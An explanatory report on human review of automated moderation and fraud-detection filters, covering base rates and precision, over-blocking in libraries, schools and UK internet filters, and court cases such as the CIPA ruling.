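# Human Review of Automated Moderation and Decision Systems: Over-Filtering, Bias and Contextual Judgement

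## What does it mean to keep a human reviewer in the loop?

Public bodies and online platforms use automated filters to sort more material than their staff could read. An automated filter is software that blocks, removes or flags items or people. It may look for keywords, match records against a database, or run a language model or a trained classifier, a program that has learned from past cases how to sort new ones. Schools use filters to block web pages, social media companies to remove posts, and benefit agencies to pick out claims for fraud checks. Filters make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is a human in the loop, meaning a person who can change the outcome of an individual case the software handles.

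Scholars define a human "in the loop" differently. In *Humans in the Loop*, a study of how law treats such arrangements, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) mean anyone involved in one particular algorithmic decision. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) use the phrase only when the system cannot produce a decision without the person. They describe someone who merely has the power to veto as "on" the loop. They compare the first arrangement to a gate and the second to a switch. If the reviewer is off sick, cases pile up under the first arrangement because the software cannot keep deciding without them, as it would under the second.

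### One claim, from data to decision

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people of working age. New claimants who cannot manage until their first payment may ask for an advance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. It uses a classifier to look for fraud among the requests. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of December 2025, describes the process.

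Suppose a woman who has just lost her job asks for an advance. A model uses her claim data to estimate, in real time, the probability that the request is fraudulent. If this score is above a threshold, the level at which the system flags or acts on a case, the request goes to an employee for review, according to the barristers' magazine *Counsel*. Her money stays on hold during the review, according to *Universal Credit*, a BBC news report on the scheme. The employee looks at the available information and approves or declines the request. If the employee declines it, she can appeal in the ordinary way or ask again.

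If the woman is honest, she is a false positive, meaning an eligible person whom the filter flags, whatever the employee later decides. If the employee approves her request, the only harm is a delay, which DWP says has a median of one day. If the employee refuses it, the mistake becomes over-blocking, which means blocking, removing or denying things that the rule was not meant to catch. A fraudster who scores below the threshold is a false negative, and the model does not flag that request for review.

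The precision of such a filter is the share of flagged cases that are in fact violations, and the base rate is the share of all cases that are. DWP finds its model about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a randomly chosen control group, so its precision is roughly three times the base rate. Where fraud is rare, most of the flagged people can still be honest. The measurement also depends on the reviewers, because DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the system, counts a flag as correct when an employee went on to refuse payment. An employee who wrongly refuses an honest claimant therefore raises the model's measured precision.

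Somebody has to choose the threshold for flagging people. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also flags more honest people. Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a model with 315 inputs to give every welfare recipient a risk score between 0 and 1, then ranked them by score. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found that officials referred the top 10 percent for investigation. A cut-off by rank flags the same share of people every year, regardless of how much fraud there is.

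Online platforms let software make some decisions and leave others to people, unlike the British scheme, in which software advises and a person decides. *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), a report by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes the path of a typical post, drawing on discussions with six companies, including Facebook and YouTube. When a user uploads something, software compares it with databases of known prohibited material and, with no human involvement, blocks it if it finds a match. Posts that pass this check go live, usually within seconds, and a classifier or another user may then flag them to a human moderator. Some companies also let the software remove flagged posts by itself, most commonly spam.

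Software that only advises can still affect what happens. Moderators cannot get to every flagged post at once, so algorithms order their queue, and a post at the bottom stays as it is for longer. Similarly, DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* model picks out messages in which a claimant may be at risk of harm, so that staff can answer those sooner. Wrongly flagging a message wastes a few minutes of an employee's time, while missing one may leave someone in distress waiting in the ordinary queue.

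### Four places to put a person

In review before action, as in the advances scheme, a person checks the flagged case before the agency refuses a payment or the platform blocks a post. This can stop a false positive before it does much harm, but it takes time and does nothing about false negatives, because the reviewer sees only what the filter has flagged. As Ofcom points out, leaving flagged posts up until they are reviewed means fewer wrongful removals but keeps harmful material up for longer, and taking them down pending review has the opposite effect. A harmless post that is taken down is in effect blocked until a moderator is free to check it. Having people read everything before publication would expose both kinds of error, but few platforms do this because of the cost and because users may dislike it.

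Escalation saves labour by sending people only some of the cases. The software decides the cases it scores as clear and passes the doubtful ones to a person, a step known as deferral. This works when the software scores a case as ambiguous, but it doesn't catch confident mistakes. For example, a joke that reads exactly like a threat may get a very high score and so never reach a reviewer. An agency can also escalate cases based on their stakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends individual human approval for decisions above a certain value and for those that affect a vulnerable population.

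An appeal comes after the action, and unlike any earlier check, it lets the person affected supply facts that were never in the file. But it helps only those who learn of the decision, understand it and have the energy to contest it. A successful appeal can restore a payment, but it doesn't undo the harm of weeks without money, and a post about a vote is of little use if it is restored after the vote. Appeals mostly correct false positives. Some platforms also let users challenge a decision to leave a post up, but people are unlikely to appeal against a benefit payment they should not have received.

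With sampling, staff or auditors review a selection of past decisions, which can reveal patterns that no single case shows. When DWP compared groups of claimants in this way, it found that its model flagged foreign nationals more often than UK nationals, although employees were no more likely to reject the foreign nationals' requests once flagged. The department decided to retrain the model. A sample can also reveal false negatives if it includes cases the filter let through. However, Baum and Laux note that periodic audits change how the system behaves in future and leave past decisions as they were. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes a similar point about reviewing aggregate performance, which can handle large numbers of decisions but catches harm to individuals late. An agency may reopen a wrong decision that an auditor finds, but people outside the sample with the same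 grievance have to wait until someone looks for them.

### Why officials have discretion at all

Human reviewers have more to do than check the software's calculations, because rules cannot settle every case. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) gives the classic account of why they cannot. It describes teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges, who deal directly with the public and whose daily decisions add up to government policy in practice. The public wants these officials to treat everyone alike but also to show what Lipsky calls "compassion for special circumstances", and the two demands are hard to reconcile.

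Lipsky saw several obstacles to removing discretion from these jobs. Some situations are too complicated to script; no police officer could carry instructions for every hostile encounter. Others need somebody to respond to the human side, as when a court considers why someone broke the law. Discretion also supports workers' self-respect and encourages clients to believe that the worker can help them, which Lipsky thought lends legitimacy to the welfare state. Adding rules does not necessarily reduce discretion. Welfare regulations were so long, and changed so often, that workers could be expected to follow only the basics.

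Officials can still use their discretion badly. Lipsky's workers have too many cases and too few resources, so they invent shortcuts. At best these are a fair way of processing people in bulk, and at worst they amount to favouritism and stereotyping. Reformers therefore reduce discretion in some places and expand it in others. Lipsky describes health planners who wrote a fixed format for ambulance dispatchers to follow, while others wanted to replace hospital admission clerks with health professionals, who would be more alert to what was wrong with a patient. A reviewer with hundreds of flagged cases to clear is under the same pressure to take shortcuts.

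Lawyers discuss the problem as a choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule, because one fact decides whether a driver broke it. A law against driving faster than is reasonable is a standard, because somebody has to consider the road, the weather and the traffic before applying it. Under the speed limit, a careful driver who exceeds 65 on an empty motorway breaks the law, while a reckless one doing 60 in fog does not. The rule is therefore both over-inclusive and under-inclusive, and a filter that over-blocks is over-inclusive in the same way.

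Kaplow (1992), however, argued in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply, so a rule should be cheaper overall where the same question comes up thousands of times. Kaplow also separated the choice between rule and standard from the question of how detailed a law should be. Rotterdam's model, with its 315 inputs, was far more detailed than a speed limit, but it was still a rule in Kaplow's sense because its content was settled before the next case arrived.

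### What software does better

Much of the case for software rests on how easily it applies a rule. It works through a case almost instantly, doesn't tire or get bored, and generally gives the same answer to the same inputs. People are much less consistent. Crootof and colleagues cite research in which juvenile court judges gave higher sentences, on average, in the week after the local university unexpectedly lost a football game. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) criticizes how governments use these tools, but accepts that there is evidence of algorithms predicting more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants on questions that matter for policy.

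Without a filter, the burden on everybody is often heavier. Before DWP had its model, it required all Universal Credit claimants to attend a face-to-face appointment, where staff checked their circumstances before paying an advance. A one-day delay for a flagged minority is reasonable by comparison. But the model has saved less than the department's talk of an effective control might suggest. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reported an official disclosure that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 flagged requests that staff then rejected. Estimated losses on advances had fallen by much more, mostly because of other measures.

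Software may also leave less room for officials' prejudice. A model that never receives a claimant's accent cannot be influenced by it, as a caseworker might be. But a model can learn prejudice from past decisions, and Green points to government algorithms that were biased against women, minorities and people on low incomes. The stronger argument for software is that its bias is easier to detect, because an analyst can run a program on thousands of cases and measure whom it flags, which is hard to do with a caseworker's private attitudes. This still requires data about the claimants. DWP could test its model for only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional equality questions.

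### Contextual judgement

Consistency becomes a fault when the software does not account for the fact that should decide the case. Contextual judgement is a decision that depends on purpose, speaker, circumstances or facts outside the record the software reads. For example, a student might receive a message full of racial insults, post a screenshot of it and ask her school to act. A filter that searches for the insults would flag both her post and the original message because they contain the same words, even though the speaker and purpose differ.

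Or suppose a fire destroys a man's flat, and he asks for a benefit advance three days after changing both his address and his bank account. His fraud score is high because many past frauds had those two features, but a housing officer across town can confirm the fire. A better program might read the student's caption and leave her post alone, but no program can find the fire in data that do not mention it, so someone has to ask what happened.

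Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgement can meaningfully provide individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits without generalising from earlier ones. A classifier works by generalising from earlier cases, so even a very accurate one would fall short of this. Crootof and colleagues are warier of tailoring decisions to each case. They observe that every case is special in some respect, and that an agency that adjusts all of them gives up equal treatment and efficiency, as well as accuracy when the reviewer is wrong.

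Putting a person into an automated process creates a new system with weaknesses of its own. Often the person's job is to stay alert while the software does the rest, and people are bad at that. Most governments would like both the consistency of a machine and the judgement of a person, and a human in the loop looks like the way to get them. Crootof and colleagues call this reasoning the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old habit among engineers of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at" and dividing the work accordingly.

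## Why do automated filters flag so much that is harmless?

How much a reviewer can correct depends on why the filter made the mistake. Some false positives come from crude matching, which a better program would avoid. Others occur even with good software, because real violations are rare or the data lacks the fact needed to decide the case.

### Matching words and files

The simplest filter has a list of banned strings and flags any text that contains one. When the American internet provider AOL entered the British market in 1996, people in the town of Scunthorpe could not sign up because the second to fifth letters of the town's name spell an obscenity. *What Made Scunthorpe Famous* (Smith, 2016) reports that customer support told one of them that AOL now spelled the name differently. People still call this kind of error the Scunthorpe problem.

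In *Volume 18, Issue 10* (1996) of The Risks Digest, an online forum about computer hazards, Peter Miller pointed out that such a filter might flag an encrypted message that contained the same four letters by accident. Encrypted email typically looks like random text drawn from 64 characters, including capital and small letters, so a filter that ignores capitalisation would find any given four-letter word about once every million characters.

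A filter that matched only whole words would not have blocked "Scunthorpe", and the Language Log blog post *Taboo toponymy* calls matching parts of words much more dangerous. But whole words also have harmless uses. In 1995 AOL banned the word "breast", then relented after breast cancer patients protested for several days (ACLU, 1995). Thirty years later, a Pentagon search for terms such as "gay" flagged pictures of the Enola Gay, the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, according to an official quoted by Bowman (2025). Programmers can add exceptions, but only for cases someone has anticipated.

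Platforms often check posts against databases of digital fingerprints, or hashes, of prohibited material, and a correct match can still lead to a wrongful removal. If a human rights group reposts an extremist's video as evidence of a crime, the fingerprint is the same, so the filter removes both copies. *Content Moderation, Human Rights Due Diligence, and Government Demands* (2025), a report from the Global Network Initiative, a forum that includes technology companies, finds that keyword and hash tools routinely take down documentation of abuses for this reason.

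### Matching records

Benefit agencies rely more on data matching, in which software compares a claim with other records and flags any that do not fit. Those records may be out of date or belong to someone else. Even accurate records can mislead, because agencies often substitute a fact they have for one they lack. In the same issue of The Risks Digest, Bob Frankston passed on a radio story about a California legislator who wondered why she was receiving literature for single parents. The state did not record whether a child's parents were married, so it assumed that parents with different surnames were single.

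### Learning from examples

A classifier can learn from past cases to treat harmless features as signs of a violation. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial services that score text for hate speech, including products from OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. In one experiment, they replaced the word for a minority group with the word for its majority counterpart and changed nothing else, so any difference in score came from that word. The effect varied in size and was small for some groups, but all five services gave higher scores to sentences that mentioned gay people.

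Outsiders cannot inspect the data the companies used to train these services, but Hartmann and colleagues found that in one research collection, 85 percent of the sentences containing such minority terms were labelled as hate speech. A program trained on examples like these would learn to treat the word "gay" as a warning sign. It would flag people who describe themselves as gay or who argue against abuse, and miss insults that avoid the usual words. The audit found both kinds of error.

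Classifiers also make more mistakes close to the line between harmful and harmless. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026), a study commissioned by a software company, tested a product that scans messages for fraud, bullying and similar harms. The product flagged none of 99 ordinary messages on unrelated subjects, but it flagged 10 of 171 messages that kept most of the wording of a harmful message but left out the harmful part, such as a request for money or a security code.

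### When violations are rare

A filter with low error rates can still flag mostly harmless posts when violations are rare. Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts, of which 5,000 (0.5 percent) break its rules. A filter that catches 95 percent of the violations flags 4,750 of them. If it also wrongly flags 2 percent of the 995,000 harmless posts, that adds 19,900 false positives. The filter's precision, the share of flagged posts that break the rules, is then about 19 percent (4,750 of 24,650), even though it classifies about 98 percent of all posts correctly. Precision is this low because there are 199 times as many harmless posts as violations.

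In general, if *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of violations the filter catches and *w* the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags, then:

precision = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*w*)

If half of the posts were violations, the same filter would have a precision of 98 percent. Developers often test their products on collections with roughly this balance, so the results look far better than what moderators will experience. In Tuzhykov's English test of messages that trick people into giving up money or access, 95.7 percent of the product's flags were correct. If only 1 percent of real messages were harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of about 18 percent. Tuzhykov's cautious lower bound, which allows for the small number of test messages, is 8.3 percent. Ignoring the base rate is known as the base-rate fallacy, for which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites a 1980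 paper by Bar-Hillel.

Real posts show the same effect. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) read 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky and judged 2.7 percent of them unsafe. When four general-purpose AI models applied Bluesky's rules to these posts, 31 to 55 percent of the posts each model flagged were unsafe by the researchers' judgement. On another 1,000 posts, which Bluesky's moderation service had already labelled, the figure was 87 or 88 percent. But the researchers judged 84 percent of that second set unsafe, so flagging every post would have scored 84 percent.

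### Moving the threshold

Suppose the operator of the imaginary platform raises the threshold, and the filter then catches only 80 percent of violations but wrongly flags just 0.2 percent of harmless posts.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 4,750 | 4,000 |
| Violations missed | 250 | 1,000 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 19,900 | 1,990 |
| Precision | 19% | 67% |

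Moderators who spend a minute on each flagged post would need about 411 hours at the lower threshold and 100 at the higher one. The lower threshold catches 750 more violations but also flags 17,910 more harmless posts, or about 24 for each extra violation. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the violation and on what happens to a flagged post. Delaying 24 harmless messages for an hour may be reasonable if it stops one threat against a child, but deleting 24 harmless posts to remove one swear word is hard to defend.

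Some operators accept filters that miss many harmful items. Majumdar and colleagues found that, in their random sample of Bluesky posts, every flag from the network's own moderation service was correct, but the service caught only 12 percent of the unsafe posts. These figures are rough because the sample contained so few unsafe posts. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compared models built for moderation with general-purpose ones. The specialised models raised fewer false alarms on average, but two of them missed 34.5 and 50.2 percent of the harmful items.

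A threshold that suits one setting may be wrong for another with a different base rate. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated images and calculated that if 1 percent of images were synthetic, 57 percent of one detector's flags would be correct. For a combination of several detectors, the figure would be 13 percent, because the combination wrongly flagged 9.4 times as many real images. The paper recommends that operators set thresholds using their own base rate, which requires someone to check a sample of ordinary traffic first.

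Sometimes the classifier is fine and only the threshold is wrong. In Tuzhykov's English-language test of messages about problem gambling, the product gave every harmful message a higher risk score than every harmless one, so a suitable threshold would have separated them perfectly. But the product's own rule for recommending action missed 14.4 percent of the harmful messages.

### Cases that look the same

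Cases with identical records get the same score, so no threshold can separate them. Suppose 100 people apply for a grant meant for those without an income, and each has received the same amount in their bank account. For 70 of them the money is wages. The other 30 collected it from relatives to pay for a funeral, a situation that Daily Maverick, a South African news outlet, describes in an article about a grant with automated bank checks. The software can flag all 100 and wrongly stop 30, or flag nobody and miss 70.

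A reviewer who sees only the same bank statements can't judge the cases any better than the filter. Suppose she knows that about 30 of the 100 applicants are eligible and clears 30 at random. On average, nine of those will have funeral money and 21 will have wages, so she decides 58 cases correctly, whereas flagging everyone would have been correct in 70. To do better, she needs more information, such as the undertaker's invoice.

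*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) offers a test of whether a person adds anything to programs' predictions. It calls a group of cases indistinguishable when, within the group, the predictions of every program under consideration have almost no correlation with the true outcomes. If an expert's predictions do correlate with the outcomes in that group, the expert is contributing something the programs lack. The paper proves that when this correlation is strong enough, a simple formula based on the expert's judgement has a lower average squared error within the group than any of the programs.

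An expert can catch things that software misses without being more accurate overall. A doctor in an emergency room may predict worse than software on average but notice, by examining a patient, something missing from the electronic record. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) makes this point in criticizing the usual practice of comparing a person's accuracy with a program's. An agency that dropped its reviewers because the software was more accurate on average could lose the only people able to correct some of the software's errors.

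People can also help without new facts if they read the record better. Alur and colleagues compared three radiologists with eight programs on 500 chest X-rays, looking for a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists and the programs did about equally well. In 148 cases, all eight programs reported a collapse. Among these, the radiologists, who had only the same images, correctly cleared between 19 and 48 percent of the patients without a collapse, but missed between 7 and 27 percent of the real ones. A majority vote of five other radiologists determined the correct answers, which may have favoured the human readers.

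*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examined 50 posts that Bluesky had labelled but most of the study's annotators considered safe. The automated mistakes included film stills, pop album covers and body art that resembled self-harm. A moderator who recognises the film already has enough information and only has to consider what the rule is for. Other posts were replies, and the annotators could not assess their tone or intent because they were not shown the conversation above them. Showing them the conversation might have solved this, but hiring more annotators would not have. The same goes for software, so the remedy is sometimes to give the reviewer, human or automated, more of the missing context.

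### Who pays for a wrong flag

Operators often have more to fear from missing a harmful case than from flagging a harmless one. If a benefit agency pays a fraudster, it loses money and may face questions from the press. If it refuses an honest applicant, the applicant bears most of the loss and may never learn that software was involved. The Global Network Initiative describes a similar imbalance in laws that require platforms to reduce harmful content. These laws may mention freedom of expression, but their enforcement provisions concentrate on moderation, so platforms may err on the side of removing too much. This warning comes from discussions among the forum's members, who did not measure how much platforms remove as a result.

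Customers may also want over-blocking. *Over-Filtering The Internet* (Smith, 2025) quotes an executive at the company behind CyberSitter, a 1990s home filter, who said that blocking gay and lesbian sites had to some extent driven its sales. In 2004 Google had to explain why its optional SafeSearch filter was hiding the Sussex Archaeological Society, whose name contains "sex". Google's Matt Cutts said that people who turned the filter on were mostly happy for it to be "on the conservative side".

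Complaints can lead operators to filter less when the people affected notice and organise, as breast cancer patients on AOL did. The makers of SurfWatch, another early filter, stopped blocking sites on the basis of sexual orientation after complaints from a gay rights group. Human review before action can also give operators a reason to flag fewer harmless posts. At the lower threshold in the example above, staff would spend more than 330 hours checking the 19,900 harmless posts. If the software blocks those posts automatically, nearly all the burden of the mistakes falls on users.

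Appeals reduce the pressure on the operator to repair the filter. In 2016, twenty years after AOL's mistake, Facebook would not let a band called October Drift pay to promote posts about a concert in Scunthorpe. In The Independent's *Facebook bans users from promoting posts with the word ‘Scunthorpe’ in them*, the band said that such posts seemed to get through on appeal, but last-minute ones were often approved only after the concert. The band explained the fault in every appeal, but Facebook did not change the filter.

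## What have filters in libraries, schools and government offices wrongly blocked?

In 2000 the US Congress passed the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA), which requires schools and public libraries to use filters if they accept federal help paying for internet access. A library's filters must block obscene images and child pornography for everyone, and images that are harmful to minors for minors. The law covers only images, but the filters of the time could analyze only text. After a trial in 2002, a court found that they wrongly blocked pages about churches, politics, health, careers, sport and travel.

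The libraries, readers and website publishers who sued the government won that trial, arguing that CIPA made libraries violate the constitutional right to free speech. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision in *United States v. American Library Association* (2003). Six of the nine justices voted to uphold the law, and all six relied on the safeguard that an adult could ask a librarian to unblock a wrongly blocked page.

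### Asking the librarian

CIPA lets a library switch off the filter for an adult who has a lawful purpose. Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for four justices, thought this resolved any constitutional problem with over-blocking. The government's lawyer had told the court that readers would not have to explain their requests. The trial judges had worried that some people would be too embarrassed to ask, but Rehnquist replied that the Constitution does not guarantee library research without embarrassment. Justice Breyer compared the request to asking for a book from closed stacks or from another library. Justice Kennedy gave more conditional support. He saw "little to this case" if librarians unblocked pages without significant delay, but he left open a new challenge to any library that could not.

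The three dissenters doubted that the safeguard would work. Justice Stevens pointed out that people are unlikely to know what a filter is blocking, so they can't tell whether it is worth asking for access. He compared the law to one that kept much of a library's collection in unmarked, locked rooms. Justice Souter noted that under CIPA a library "may" unblock a page but does not have to, and that the trial court had found unblocking could take days and might be impossible in small branches. He would have accepted the law if adults could get an unfiltered computer simply by asking. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how librarians would behave, and the justices had little evidence about that.

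A rural library system in Washington State later refused to switch off its filter for adults. Readers could ask for a particular site, and staff would unblock it if they thought it suitable for all ages. According to Library Journal, the people who sued in 2006 included a woman who could not research youth smoking for an academic assignment and a photographer who could not look up art galleries. In April 2012 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington upheld the policy in *Bradburn v. North Central Regional Library District*. The court accepted that children and adults shared small rooms in most branches, and that the library probably could not offer internet access without federal money.

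One detail of the case supports Stevens. In *Bradburn v. N. Cent. Reg'l Library Dist*, a related ruling by the state's supreme court, Chief Justice Madsen (2010) records that the filter had blocked the website of a magazine called Women and Guns. The library agreed this was a mistake, but nobody had reported it before the lawsuit. Twenty of the 28 branches had only one librarian, who would have been easy to find but may have had little time for such requests.

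### Health sites at three settings

While the Supreme Court case was pending, the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health policy charity, published a test of how much health information internet filters blocked. In *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, Richardson, Resnick and colleagues searched the web as a teenager might and collected 2,467 health sites and 516 pornographic ones. They tried to open the sites through seven filters, six of them common in schools and libraries, and calculated the average share that the filters blocked at each setting.

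| Filter setting | Health sites blocked | Pornographic sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 1.4% | 87% |
| Moderate | 5% | 90% |
| Most restrictive | 24% | 91% |

At their strictest setting, the filters blocked about 17 times as many health sites as at their loosest, but hardly any more pornography. Among the sites the study tested, they blocked roughly 560 more health sites and about 20 more pornographic ones. The choice of product mattered much less. At the loosest setting, the best filter blocked 0.6 percent of health sites and the worst blocked 2.3 percent.

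The errors mostly affected sites about sexual health. Even at the loosest setting, the filters blocked about 10 percent of the health sites that came up in some searches related to sex, such as "condoms" or "gay". At the strictest setting, they blocked about half of all sexual health sites, according to The Advocate's *Study* (2002), a news report on the findings. The filters would rarely have blocked a teenager looking up diabetes but might have repeatedly blocked one looking up HIV.

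KFF's own summary, *See No Evil* (2002), concluded that filters could block pornography without significantly impeding access to health information, as long as they were not set at their strictest. But administrators did not seem to prefer the loosest setting. InternetNews' *Study* describes a survey of 20 school districts and library systems in which only one used it. When a librarian unblocks a single site, the setting stays the same, so the next reader who wants a different blocked site has to ask again.

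### What school filters block now

Twenty years later, The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, asked 26 American school districts for a month of their filter records. Sixteen supplied them, and most of the others refused, citing cybersecurity. *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn* (2024) reports that the 16 districts' filters had logged more than 1.9 billion blocks. This number is hard to interpret because it includes blocked advertisements and other parts of pages that pupils might never have missed. It also includes blocks on visitors, for whom some districts set stricter limits, as *How We Investigated Web Censorship in Schools* (2024) explains. The sample is not typical of the country either, since the reporters began with the 15 districts that had banned the most books.

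In the Rockwood school district in Missouri, the filter kept one pupil from seeing pictures of eyes for an art project, another from seeing a photograph of the sprinter Florence Griffith Joyner, and a third from reading analyses of the *Odyssey*. In Forsyth County, Georgia, the school filter blocked videos about Picasso, a physics lesson and children's songs about the days of the week. A teacher elsewhere wanted her class to read Emily Dickinson's letters on the Internet Archive, a free digital library, but her district blocked the whole site, according to The Markup's *Online Censorship in Schools Leaves Teachers in the Lurch Too* (2024).

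Some unwelcome blocks result from a district's choices rather than a software error. Rockwood chose to block its software's "human sexuality" category, which covers support sites for gay and transgender people. Middle school pupils therefore could not open the website of the Trevor Project, a suicide prevention charity for young LGBTQ+ people, although they could read the sites of religious groups that oppose gay rights. The Trevor Project's site is not obscene, so this is over-blocking by the standard of CIPA, but the filter did what administrators had asked of it. A reviewer who only checks whether the software has categorised a site correctly would find no error.

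In ten of the 16 districts, pupils had no way to appeal against a block. They could ask through a teacher in three districts and directly in the other three. Rockwood, one of those last three, unblocked the Trevor Project for high school pupils after individual requests, but not for younger ones.

Changing a whole category took much longer. Cameron Samuels, a pupil in Katy, Texas, found the Trevor Project blocked in the 2018–19 school year, as a ninth grader, and filed a formal grievance as a senior. Administrators rejected it, but the school board overruled them and opened the category to high school pupils when Samuels was about to leave. The mother of two younger pupils asked for the same change in elementary schools. The board refused, and she complained to the federal Department of Education.

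More recent reports show the same problem in ordinary lessons. The Markup's *Online Censorship In Schools Is 'More Pervasive' Than Expected, New Data Shows* (2025) describes a Spanish teacher in California who had prepared a class on news broadcasts using links to the television network Telemundo. Every link led to a picture of a padlock, so the teacher had to fill the 90 minutes with vocabulary lists and online quizzes. Unblocking the site the next day would have been too late for that lesson.

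In a national survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, about 70 percent of both teachers and pupils said that filters get in the way of assignments. A year earlier, 57 percent of teachers had said so. The share was 62 percent in high-poverty schools and 50 percent in other schools. Pupils with a laptop and internet access at home can finish their research there, as the Californian pupil who described the Telemundo lesson does whenever she can.

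Staff can sometimes fix a wrongful block quickly. At a high school in Connecticut, a pupil preparing a politics project searched for information about campaign money and Senator Dick Blumenthal, and the filter blocked the search because of the senator's first name. Another pupil could not read about an alleged rape at Cornell University because the article contained the word "assault". The Lakeville Journal reports that the school's technology staff unblock sites when teachers ask, and a health teacher there called them very helpful. But he had also wanted his class to search freely and learn to recognise bad health information. Unblocking approved sites does not help much with that, because the pupils need to see whatever a search turns up.

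### Counselling and charity sites in Britain

British internet providers filter home and mobile connections to protect children, under agreements with the government that Parliament never wrote into law. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights, built a tool that shows whether providers block a site and forwards complaints to them. Its report *Collateral Damage in the War Against Online Harms* examines 1,881 complaints made through the tool. More than 1,300 succeeded. The unblocked sites included 98 for counselling, support and mental health and more than 55 for charities and other non-profits. Filters had also blocked at least 59 sites that help victims of domestic violence or sexual abuse, and were still blocking 14 of them when the group wrote the report.

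These figures come from sites that people reported, so they do not give an error rate. The group also tested about 9,000 websites of Scottish charities and found around 50 (0.6 percent) blocked by at least one provider. One belonged to Say Women, a Glasgow project for young women who have survived rape or abuse. The risk was small for most charities, but people in a crisis may not try again if the first website does not open.

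The person who pays the bill can switch the filter off. This does not help a teenager who does not want to explain the request to a parent, or someone whose abusive partner holds the account. Otherwise the provider has to correct the mistake. In 2018 providers took an average of eight days to answer the group's reports, and Vodafone took 21. Of the 1,072 reports sent that year, 294 went missing, and the group believed that 153 of those should have led to a site being unblocked. Mobile customers and site owners could appeal to the British Board of Film Classification, but there was no appeal for home broadband. BT replied automatically that an outside supplier ran the filter and that BT was not involved.

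A working group on over-blocking announced in 2015 that no website owner had used the official channel to report a wrongful block. The Open Rights Group argues that this is because most owners never suspect their site is blocked. A watchmaker or a dressmaker has no reason to check whether a filter meant for pornography is blocking their shop's website, and customers who can't open the site may go elsewhere.

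The same doubt applies to reassuring accounts from schools. The technology chief of Manatee County, Florida, told The Markup that filters now categorise the web well and that few teachers ask him to unblock anything. He may be right about the software, but the reporters also met pupils who did not know they could ask for a site to be unblocked, and others who had asked and been refused.

### The case for filters

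Under CIPA, a school can lose its federal subsidy for filtering too little but faces no penalty for filtering too much. This leads to policies like those administrators in Rockwood and Manatee described, which block a category unless someone can show an educational reason to open it. Administrators also have a duty to the children. Even Justice Souter, who voted against CIPA, would have upheld it if only children's access had been at stake. Rehnquist thought the alternatives to filtering also had drawbacks, since librarians watching people's screens would be far more intrusive than software.

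Filters block much of what they are meant to block, as the Kaiser test showed, but pupils can often get around them. Three-quarters of teachers in the 2025 survey said their pupils used workarounds, and the boy researching Senator Blumenthal pointed out that anyone looking for inappropriate material would use a phone. The Open Rights Group also cites a 2017 paper from the Oxford Internet Institute, which found no convincing evidence that filters shield young adolescents from bad experiences online. This evidence doesn't prove that filters are useless for small children, who are more likely to stumble on pornography than to search for it.

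Another defence is that better software will over-block less, particularly if it checks each page separately. This would help where a school blocks a whole site because of a few pages. One pupil, for example, could not read a *Slate* article about gay rights because her school blocked the entire magazine. But a filter in the provider's network generally cannot read encrypted traffic, so it has to allow or block an entire platform. Filtering by the words on each page can also cause mistakes, as it did with the article about the alleged assault at Cornell.

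Independent tests disagree partly because they sample different sites. In the Washington library case, Bennett Haselton, a critic of filters, measured errors on randomly selected web domains. Resnick objected in *Bradburn et al v. North Central Regional Library District* that library users mostly visit popular sites, where he expected fewer mistakes because the vendor would take more care over them. Resnick had worked on the Kaiser study but was now the library's paid expert, at $400 an hour. His own test confirmed what he expected. Both approaches are reasonable, but Resnick's is closer to what a typical reader experiences, while Haselton's better reflects the risk to an obscure website. In the Open Rights Group's data, too, small firms seemed more likely to be blocked than large ones. Neither Resnick's test nor the Kaiser study covers the products that schools use now.

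### Comments that nobody saw

Government agencies also filter what the public writes to them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research in the United States, invites comments on its Facebook and Instagram pages but forbids "off-topic" ones. It did not have the staff to read every comment, so it drew up lists of keywords and let the platforms hide any comment that contained one. The lists included "animal", "testing", "cruel", "monkey" and "PETA" (the campaign group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals).

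PETA and two other campaigners sued in September 2021, and the appeal court ruled in their favour in *People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals v. Tabak* (Garcia, 2024). One NIH post showed the eye of an anaesthetised zebrafish under a microscope. The filter would have hidden a reply calling such animal testing cruel, even though the government's lawyers admitted that the reply would have been about the picture. Many other NIH posts were about animal research, so the lists routinely hid relevant comments.

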